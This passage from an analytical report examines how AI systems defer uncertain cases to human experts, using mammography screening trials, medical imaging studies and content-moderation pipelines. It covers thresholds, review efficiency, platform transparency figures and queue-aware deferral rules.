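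RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy in which AI decided the 38% of exams where its prediction was certain and left the other 61.9% to double reading by radiologists. The strategy recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for standard double reading, and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The certain predictions included suspicious exams as well as normal ones, so the AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. When its prediction was certain, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result and therefore have their exams read by radiologists.

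These exams dated from 2003 to 2018, and the researchers counted readings but did not measure how long they took. The AI model came from the vendor ScreenPoint Medical, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The Dutch Research Council, the Dutch Cancer Society and Health Holland funded the project.

### Live use with every exam still read

The PRAIM study tested decision referral in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software was a later version of the Vara system that Leibig and colleagues had tested, and Vara employees were among the authors.

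In live use, the AI advised radiologists, who made the decisions. It tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. For the 1.5% of exams with the most suspicious scores, a "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist had first judged the exam unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Two radiologists still read every exam, and a consensus conference followed if either found it suspicious.

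Radiologists chose for each exam whether to open it in the AI viewer or in their usual software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the control group consisted of the 201,079 for whom neither did.

This freedom made the groups hard to compare. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and annotations made in different viewers were awkward to display together at consensus conferences. Eisemann and colleagues describe the selection bias as severe and had to replace their planned analysis. The new one gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the readers and the AI's tag.

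| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group found more cancers with or without the adjustment, but only the adjusted results show no increase in recalls. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. It found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias.

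The safety net accounts for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

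Full automation might have missed the cancers that radiologists found in exams the AI software had tagged as normal. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 such exams, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where they used their usual software instead of the AI viewer, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, could explain the lower rate in the AI group. But the counts are small and the radiologists chose which exams to read with the AI viewer, so there may be other reasons. Both rates also leave out any cancers the radiologists overlooked.

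Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so these figures don't show how much time the AI saved. Exams tagged normal may be quicker to read even without the tag.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Adjusted detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some cases of DCIS would never become dangerous, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. A higher detection rate is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in cancers that appear after a normal screening result.

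Eisemann and colleagues also calculated retrospectively what would have happened if exams tagged normal had gone unread. This would have removed 56.7% of the readings and missed the 20 cancers, but adjusted detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. No German clinic in the study actually left an exam unread.

### Leaving exams unread

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested that step in the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, published as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial compared ordinary double reading with an AI-based strategy on the same exams of 31,301 women. In the AI-based strategy, the AI system Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

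Under the AI strategy, 19,917 exams had no human reader, and the number of readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, this strategy found 228 cancers, against 198 for double reading. It found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that the AI had cleared, so radiologists working with AI support had missed the other 13.

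Eleven cancers in 19,917 exams is a low selective risk, about one in 1,800. Those 11 also make up 4.4% of the 252 cancers that the two strategies found between them. Most were subtle, and nine were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays taken at several angles into a layered image of the breast.

Researchers know about these 11 cancers only because radiologists read the same exams under the standard strategy. Those readings also meant that no woman bore the risk of her exam going unread. The design cannot reveal cancers that both strategies missed. It also cannot attribute later cancers to one strategy, because every woman was screened under both. As in PRAIM, the additional cancers tended to be early disease. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers.

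Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The trial's noninferiority margin, the largest worsening it would accept, was a relative increase of 5%, so the whole interval lies outside the margin. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that the recall rate had met the margin, contrary to the trial's abstract. The increase in recalls came from ordinary digital mammography, where recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%.

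An employee of ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, co-wrote an earlier study by the Córdoba group, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023).

The number of cancers such a policy misses depends on where the designer sets the threshold. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated two thresholds on 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre. They used Mirai, an open-source model that predicts a woman's risk of cancer within a year.

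| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exams left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers in unread exams | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had recalled | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining exams | 129 | 66 |

The fourth row shows the cancers that radiologists had caught but the policy would miss. With fewer exams to read, radiologists might catch more of the cancers in the remaining exams, which could make up for this loss. At the lower threshold, they would need to catch 30 of the 129 cancers they had previously missed in those exams, or 23%. At the higher threshold, even catching all 66 would leave 75 more missed cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues use a 30% improvement as an illustration, but nobody has measured the true figure.

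AITIC left 64% of exams unread and still found more cancers overall, which looks better than the results in either column of the table. But its AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists in the exams they did read, whereas Bernstein and colleagues modelled only the removal of exams. Mirai used only the two-dimensional images, while the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some exams. The table is therefore a guide to the trade-off, but a poor forecast of how any particular product would perform.

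### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Counting interval cancers is the most direct way to check whether a change in reading has caused dangerous cancers to be missed, but it requires years of follow-up and a comparison group. The Swedish MASAI trial had both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women whom the trial randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

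MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each exam. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* describes how low-risk exams went to one reader and high-risk exams to two. The software also highlighted suspicious findings. Readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

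There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just within the preset limit of a 20% increase, so AI-supported screening was noninferior, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively.

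MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it was randomized and had public and charitable funding. It supports replacing the second reader on low-risk exams when the first reader has AI support. The trial did not separate the effect of triage from that of highlighting findings, so the extra sensitivity may come entirely from the highlighting. It also provides no direct evidence about removing the last reader, which AITIC did, because a radiologist could still catch a cancer in any exam the AI scored as low risk.

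### Savings in readings and savings in time

Most of these studies measure workload by the number of readings, which overstates the time saved if the AI takes the exams that radiologists would have read fastest. In PRAIM, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others. If those averages applied to every exam, removing the 56.7% tagged normal would save only about 43% of the reading time.

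Reading screening exams is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme. In 2024, the radiologists there read about 247,000 exams twice each, which took an estimated 6.5 person-years, or 9% of their total work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve that to 4.5%. The estimate assumes one minute per reading, but the recorded mean was 41 seconds, so the real saving could be smaller.

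Recalls take far more of radiologists' time than readings do. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, enough for 60 readings. If Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 that AI would save on reading.

Under the same assumptions, AITIC's 39,834 fewer readings would free about 660 hours, and its roughly 220 additional recalls would use up about 220 of them, a third of the saving. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of software, local testing and quality checks.

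### Easy cases and missed disease

A low error rate on the retained cases can hide missed disease outside breast screening too. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise abnormal images of the digestive tract, using 837 images of one resolution, and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions to imitate a change of equipment. Accuracy was 68.3% when the system had to classify every test image, and 85.2% on the 25% of images with the lowest uncertainty.

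Most of that gain came from recognising normal images. On the quarter of images that the system was most certain about and retained, specificity was 98.5% but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so it missed 39% of the abnormal images in that group.

Recalibrating the scores cut the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 but left the most confident quarter unchanged. When training and test images came from the same mix of resolutions, every answer in the most confident quarter was right. A hospital that checked the system only on images like the training images would have missed the problem. The change in resolution also left the models with much less training data, which may explain part of the failure.

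In liver imaging, deferral worked well at flagging scans that a network was likely to get wrong, but it left those hard cases unsolved. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three kinds of neural network to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients and tested the networks on 118 patients from other hospitals. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The best network averaged 0.37 across all patients. Deferring the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the average for the remaining cases to 0.52 and cut the rate of complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%.

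The 35 deferred cases had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, compared with 27 millilitres for the retained cases. The network marked no tumour in 22 of the deferred cases. Small tumours were almost absent from the training scans. Patients with less than 5 millilitres of tumour made up 1.9% of the training group and 31.4% of the test group. The radiologist would therefore receive most of the small tumours, with almost no useful help from the AI, because its average overlap on the deferred cases was 0.01. At a hospital with more small tumours, the same network would have to defer more cases to achieve the same quality.

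Kutlu and colleagues also tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on one set of patients would work on another. They used 15 patients from one source to set thresholds at which each network would keep 70% of cases and defer the rest to radiologists, then applied those thresholds unchanged to the 118 patients. Two networks kept somewhat more than 70%. The third, a transformer, kept only 40.7%, which would have sent radiologists about twice as many cases as planned.

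## What has deferral achieved in content moderation?

A typical moderation pipeline has the same structure as decision referral in breast screening. A classifier scores each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes posts above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human moderators. Some pipelines add a language model between the classifier and the moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve these models for ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm, that smaller models misread.

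The two thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose a post has probability *p* of breaking the rules, a wrongful removal costs *a*, a missed violation costs *b* and a review costs *r*. If moderators are always right, removing the post is cheaper than reviewing it when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *r*, and leaving it up is cheaper when *pb* is less than *r*. The platform should therefore review the post when

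$$\frac{r}{b} < p < 1-\frac{r}{a}.$$

With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, moderators see posts that score between 0.1 and 0.8, including the reported post from the first section, which scored 0.7. The range narrows as *r* increases and disappears when *r* reaches 2/3.

### Which posts should moderators see?

Platforms rarely have enough moderators to review every doubtful post. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of choosing which comments they review. In its simulation, moderators can review a share α of all comments and never make mistakes. The model ranks the comments, sends the top ones to the moderators and decides the rest itself.

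Kivlichan and colleagues define review efficiency, RE(α), as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Each of these reviews corrects one error, so the accuracy of the combined system is

$$\text{Acc}+\alpha\times\text{RE}(\alpha),$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy alone. Suppose the model is right on 92% of comments and moderators review 10%. If 40% of the reviewed comments are model errors, accuracy rises to 96%. If only 10% are, it rises to 93%, for the same amount of work.

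The common practice was to send the comments with the highest toxicity scores for human review. The alternative was to send the most uncertain ones, ranked by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.5. Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the area under the combined system's precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare classes, by about 0.05. On comments like those in the training data, changing the ranking helped more than switching to any other model in the study.

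When comments are ranked by toxicity, moderators spend their time confirming the model's decisions, because the model is usually right about the comments it scores as most toxic. Toxicity ranking caught up with uncertainty ranking in review efficiency when moderators could review a large share of comments. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the model making more false alarms than misses, so reviewing most of the comments it calls toxic catches most of its errors. Even then, the combined system of model and moderators performed better with uncertainty ranking.

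Sending moderators the most uncertain comments means they review those with scores around 0.5, which is right only if wrongful removals and missed violations are equally harmful. Some platforms may also require a moderator to approve every removal. For these platforms, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

As in cancer screening, overall accuracy was misleading. The models were trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions, 9.6% of which were toxic, and tested on comments from news sites, 2.5% of which were toxic. From the first set to the second, the basic model's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, but its score for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 0.97 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

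### Choosing in advance where the model may act

Thresholds rely on the model's scores, which can be badly wrong on unfamiliar material. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, applied a model trained on Wikipedia comments to comments from Reddit. Only 58% of the comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic. When they ran a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

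In conditional delegation, people decide before deployment where the model may act. Lai and colleagues had people do this by choosing keywords. The system reports a comment only if it contains a chosen keyword and the model predicts it is toxic. Reddit moderators already write keyword rules for a tool called AutoModerator, but those rules catch every comment containing the word, whatever its meaning.

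Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten rules each. Most of them could search a collection of comments and see the model's prediction for each one. Some of these workers also saw which words influenced each prediction, and some saw a list of the words the model relied on most. A control group wrote ordinary keyword rules without a model.

The delegation rules made the model more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit, so a larger share of the comments it reported were toxic. On Wikipedia, they also beat the control group's rules, because the model could often judge how a word was being used. For example, the word "you" is useless as an ordinary rule, but the model could often tell a personal attack from a harmless use. On Reddit, where the model was weaker, delegation did no better than ordinary rules.

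Showing people a list of the model's most important words helped them write rules faster but did not make the rules more precise. On Reddit, the group that saw the list did worse than the control group when Lai and colleagues combined each person's rules. The researchers suggest that the list led people to choose common swear words, which Reddit users often write without hostility.

Comments that no rule covered went unreported, as they do with AutoModerator. The experiment therefore measured the rules' precision and productivity, but not how many toxic comments they missed. A platform could instead send the uncovered comments to moderators or to another model.

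### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a moderation vendor. The language model must answer with one of four codes: the post breaks the policy, it does not, the evidence is inconclusive, or the policy's definition is inconclusive. The second model, a simple linear one, then uses three kinds of signal:

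- the probabilities the language model gave to the possible answers, including the gap between the top two
- the confidence it stated, from 0 to 100
- whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy

From these signals, the second model estimates the probability that the language model is right. Below a threshold, the post goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on separate data, using the formula

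$$C = c_eM+(c_r-c_e)K+c_rU.$$

Here *M* is the number of errors that go through, *K* the number that reviewers catch and *U* the number of correct decisions reviewed unnecessarily. An error costs $c_e$ and a review costs $c_r$. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of an error on an estimate of the business lost when customers leave. They set the ratio $c_r/c_e$ at about 0.64.

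The tests used language models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the costs on English texts, where accepting every decision without review would cost $127. "Best single signal" is the lowest cost achieved by using the answer probabilities in only one way, such as taking the gap between the top two.

| Language model | Best single signal | Second model | Posts reviewed with second model |
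|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | $132 | $38 | 16% |
| gpt-4o | $74 | $51 | 17% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $69 | $45 | 24% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | $122 | $77 | 25% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | $74 | $41 | 18% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | $97 | $69 | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | $98 | $56 | 23% |

The second model was clearly better than any single signal at finding errors, but the formula exaggerates the savings over using no review. It counts each caught error twice, first by leaving it out of the first term and then by subtracting its cost in the second. If each error and each review counts once, the published figures imply a cost of about $123 for gpt-4o-mini and between about $128 and $164 for the other six. Using no review costs $127, so there is little or no saving.

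This is because a review is assumed to cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so it saves money only when the language model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The double counting halves that threshold to 32%, so the formula recommends many reviews that cost more than they save. Review compares better when it costs less relative to an error. At a ratio of 0.4, with the price of an error unchanged, the same decisions for gpt-4o-mini would cost about $93.

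Results were weaker on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Even by the paper's formula, the second model had a lower cost than the best single signal for only six of nine language models. For two of the nine, accepting every decision would have had a lower cost than using the second model.

Bachar and colleagues also asked the language models to reason step by step before answering. This made the models more confident and worsened their calibration, so all the reported results use direct answers. The paper leaves out the results with reasoning, so the size of the effect is unclear.

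The two "inconclusive" codes need different responses. If a video lacks a transcript or contains an ambiguous image, an experienced reviewer may be able to resolve the doubt. But when the policy doesn't cover the case, reviewers can only guess what the platform wants, and their guesses may differ. Bachar and colleagues therefore propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to prompt a policy change or model retraining. Removing these signals raised costs, most visibly for two of the Gemini models. The experiments did not test whether routing the two kinds of case differently improves decisions.

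### When people dispute the correct label

The comparison rule from the first section depends on the probability that the expert is right, which assumes there is a right answer. A biopsy can usually supply one in breast screening, but in moderation the "correct" label is often just a majority opinion. When Meta checks the accuracy of its removals, two people may label a sampled post, with a third to break ties. This resembles double reading, but no later test can show whether the majority was right.

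Kath and colleagues describe research in which annotators agreed only moderately about statements that were toxic by implication. In another study they cite, people with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled far more messages as harmful. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post toxic. A classifier trained on majority labels is given the same label as if all of them had agreed. A moderator from the same group would disagree with that "correct" label 40% of the time, without necessarily being wrong.

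Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, treat such disagreement as a reason to defer. If a share *t* of annotators call a comment toxic, they define its disagreement as

$$d=1-2\,|t-0.5|.$$

A single neural network predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much people would disagree about it. Disagreement is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous verdict. At *t* = 0.6, it is 0.8.

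The system then applies conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The designer uses labelled comments kept out of training to find a cut-off at which the set includes the majority label 90% of the time. The 90% guarantee holds for new comments only if they come from the same distribution. The system defers a comment if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the predicted range for disagreement extends above a limit the moderators choose.

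Among comments for which both labels remained plausible, a network trained only on toxicity would have been wrong on 40.8%. Training it to predict disagreement as well barely changed this figure, which was at most 42.0%. Having two plausible labels correlated only weakly with actual disagreement (about 0.28). A classifier's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which comments people disagree about, which is a reason to predict disagreement separately.

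Villate-Castillo and colleagues used only comments with at least ten annotators. Of these, 38.5% were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the full dataset, so the deferral rates would not apply to ordinary traffic. The researchers also note that annotators sometimes disagree because of carelessness or missing context. Even when the disagreement is genuine, a moderator's view is just another opinion unless the moderator knows something the annotators did not. Villate-Castillo and colleagues argue that moderators do know more, because they understand the platform's policies and how to apply them.

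### How users value the possible decisions

If there is no agreed truth, the costs of different mistakes are also a matter of opinion. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked 160 people to judge decisions about hate speech on a fictional platform. Half of them could use numbers of any size to express how strongly they agreed or disagreed. After rescaling to a range from −100 to 100, the average values were:

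| Decision | Value to users |
|---|---|
| Correctly identifying a harmless post | +36 |
| Correctly identifying a hateful post | +18 |
| Deferring to a moderator | −5 |
| Wrongly flagging a harmless post | −17 |
| Missing a hateful post | −28 |

Participants in the study by Lammerts and colleagues rated missing a hateful post as worse than flagging a harmless one. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. The value for deferral is the least reliable, because participants agreed about it less than would be expected by chance.

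With these values, the best policy was almost never to defer. Correct decisions were valued so highly that even a doubtful decision was worth more on average than making users wait. Lammerts and colleagues then assumed that users expect correct decisions, and set the value of a correct decision to zero. On posts similar to the training data, the best policies deferred between 20% and 32%, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to between 92% and 93%. On posts from another dataset, they deferred at least 98%, because the models made too many confident mistakes.

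The survey also provides the losses needed for the two-threshold pipeline, if a correct decision counts as zero. A wrongful flag counts as 16.7, a missed hateful post as 28.1 and a deferral as 4.8. With these losses, the formula at the start of this section gives a lower threshold of 0.17 and an upper threshold of 0.71. These losses are for users only. They exclude the harm moderators suffer from reading hateful posts all day and the wages the platform pays them.

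### What large platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to log each restriction on a user's content in a public database and to publish summary reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database entries with the summary reports for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. In the database, TikTok marked 91% of its restrictions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its restrictions as manual even though most were dated the same day as the post, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no database entries as fully automated.

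Even accurate figures of this kind would not measure coverage, the share of cases that AI decides alone, because the database lists only restrictions. It excludes every post that software checked and left up.

The platforms also published performance figures for their automated systems. Facebook reported that 96% of the posts its systems flagged were violations (precision), but that the systems found only 52% of all violations (recall). For user content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.15%, which is so low that it may reflect how YouTube counted. For advertisements, YouTube's recall was above 99.9%.

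Meta began publishing worldwide figures for wrongful removals in 2025. Social Media Today quotes its results for the third quarter, when more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta added that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but users had posted hundreds of billions of items, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025, and described Meta's use of more advanced AI for enforcement.

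Appeals provide another check on moderation decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses the platforms' own reports to calculate a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, including online marketplaces. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions it reconsidered, Snapchat 12% and YouTube 10%.

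Users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these reversal rates are not error rates for moderation as a whole. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that the platform is reluctant to reverse them. Neither source separates automated decisions from human ones, so the figures cannot show whether sending a post to a moderator made a wrongful removal less likely.

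Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But they often lack the evidence to judge the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) found that, in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not provide the content it needed for an independent review.

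## What goes wrong when the experts are overloaded?

Experts can review only a limited number of cases in a given period, which is their capacity. The deferral rules so far ignore this limit and apply a fixed penalty to each review, as if an expert were always available. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from spring 2023, when Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. Overload can cause three separate failures: cases wait so long that the review comes too late, a fixed threshold sends experts more cases than they can review, and tired experts make more errors.

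### Reviews that come too late

Suppose one post arrives every minute, and a moderator has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any given minute. If the platform sends every post to the moderator, the queue grows by about 30 posts an hour. Lykouris and Weng give each post a lifetime, the period in which people still see it. Once the wait is longer than the lifetime, every review comes too late to help. If the platform sent slightly fewer than half of the posts, the moderator could review them while people can still see them.

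The two-threshold pipeline used in moderation does not adjust to the length of the queue. The queue therefore grows when many borderline posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, moderators sit idle while posts just outside the thresholds go unreviewed.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. The platform keeps or removes each post immediately, and a moderator can reverse the decision later. The classifier sorts posts into types, and posts of one type look alike to it even though some are harmful and others are not. For a post of type *k*, let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period from the better of the two decisions, $\ell_k$ the lifetime in periods, and $Q_k$ the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The post joins the queue only if

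$$\beta\, r_k \ell_k \ge Q_k .$$

The left side is the post's expected loss over its lifetime if nobody reviews it, multiplied by a constant β. The right side estimates the delay the post would cause others. Lykouris and Weng set β to $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where *K* is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime.

If there are four types of post, each with a lifetime of 2,500 periods, β is 0.01. Suppose that half of the posts of one type are harmful, and that keeping a harmful post or removing a harmless one causes a loss of 1 per period. Then $r_k$ is 0.5 and the left side is 12.5, so a new post joins the queue if at most 12 others of its type are waiting. If 95% of the posts of another type are harmful, removing them all is wrong 5% of the time. Then $r_k$ is 0.05 and the left side is 1.25, so a new post joins only if at most one other of its type is waiting.

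The size of the possible harm matters too. A type of post with a small chance of serious harm can have a higher expected loss than a type whose possible outcomes are equally likely but trivial. Sending moderators the posts with middling scores would prioritize the second type, even when the first has the higher expected loss.

The rule needs no forecast of traffic or staffing, because the length of the queue already reflects both. Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealised policy with the same capacity that reviews posts without delay. If post lifetimes become 100 times longer, the bound on the rule's extra loss per period grows about tenfold, while the extra loss from reviewing every post, or none, can grow a hundredfold.

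### The cost of joining a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule for deferring when cases queue for experts, assuming the experts are always right. In each round, at most one question arrives, and the system either gives the language model's answer or defers. The penalty is $c_e$ for a wrong answer, $c_r$ for a review, and a fixed amount per round for each waiting case. As before, $p_M$ is the probability that the model is right. Let *b* be the number of cases already waiting, and *C* the number that the experts finish before the next round. Let *V*(*n*) be the lowest expected future penalty if the next round starts with *n* cases waiting.

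Answering has an expected cost of $c_e(1-p_M)+\mathbb{E}[V(b-C)]$, and deferring costs $c_r+\mathbb{E}[V(b+1-C)]$, where the queue can never fall below zero. The system should therefore defer when

$$c_e(1-p_M) > c_r+\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b+1-C)]-\mathbb{E}[V(b-C)]\Big).$$

The difference in the large brackets is the added congestion, which is the extra future loss from having one more case in the queue. A computer can find *V* by starting at the last round and working backwards.

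The final round is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2, waiting costs 1 per case per round, and the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one case in each round. No more questions will arrive, so the only future cost is that of clearing the queue. Each case takes two rounds on average, so clearing *n* cases costs

$$V(n)=2\,\big(n+(n-1)+\dots+1\big)=n(n+1).$$

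If the system defers when the queue is empty, the experts have a 50% chance of finishing the case at once and a 50% chance of leaving it waiting, which has a cost of *V*(1) = 2. The expected congestion cost is therefore 1. Adding the review cost brings the total cost of deferring to 3, so the system defers when the model's chance of error is above 3%.

With 20 cases waiting, deferring leaves 21 or 20 cases in the queue, with equal probability. The average cost of clearing them is (462 + 420)/2 = 441. If the system answers, 20 or 19 cases remain, at an average cost of (420 + 380)/2 = 400. Deferring therefore adds 41 in congestion, which brings its total cost to 43, so the system defers only when its confidence is below 57%.

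| Cases waiting | Added congestion | Total cost of deferring | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 87% |
| 20 | 41 | 43 | 57% |
| 40 | 81 | 83 | 17% |
| 49 | 99 | 101 | never defer |

Each waiting case lowers the threshold by two percentage points. If the experts take the oldest case first, the 41 in the third row is how long the new case will wait. If they take the newest first, the new case waits one round on average but delays each of the other 20 by two rounds, so the total is still 41. In earlier rounds, a longer queue also increases the delay caused by deferring later questions, so with these penalties the threshold is never above 97%.

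If waiting carried no penalty, the threshold would be 98% regardless of queue length, as in Chow's rule with *d* at 0.02. Under the queue-aware rule, users get worse answers when the experts are busy. With 20 cases waiting, a user gets the model's answer even if it has a 40% chance of being wrong. This policy is optimal only if the designer has set the waiting penalty correctly. In one simulation, raising that penalty a hundredfold cut the average queue from 2.8 cases to 0.2 and the share of deferred cases from 50% to 23%, but accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. For an AI agent, holding an action until an expert is available may be better than acting on a doubtful decision.

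### Learning only from deferred cases

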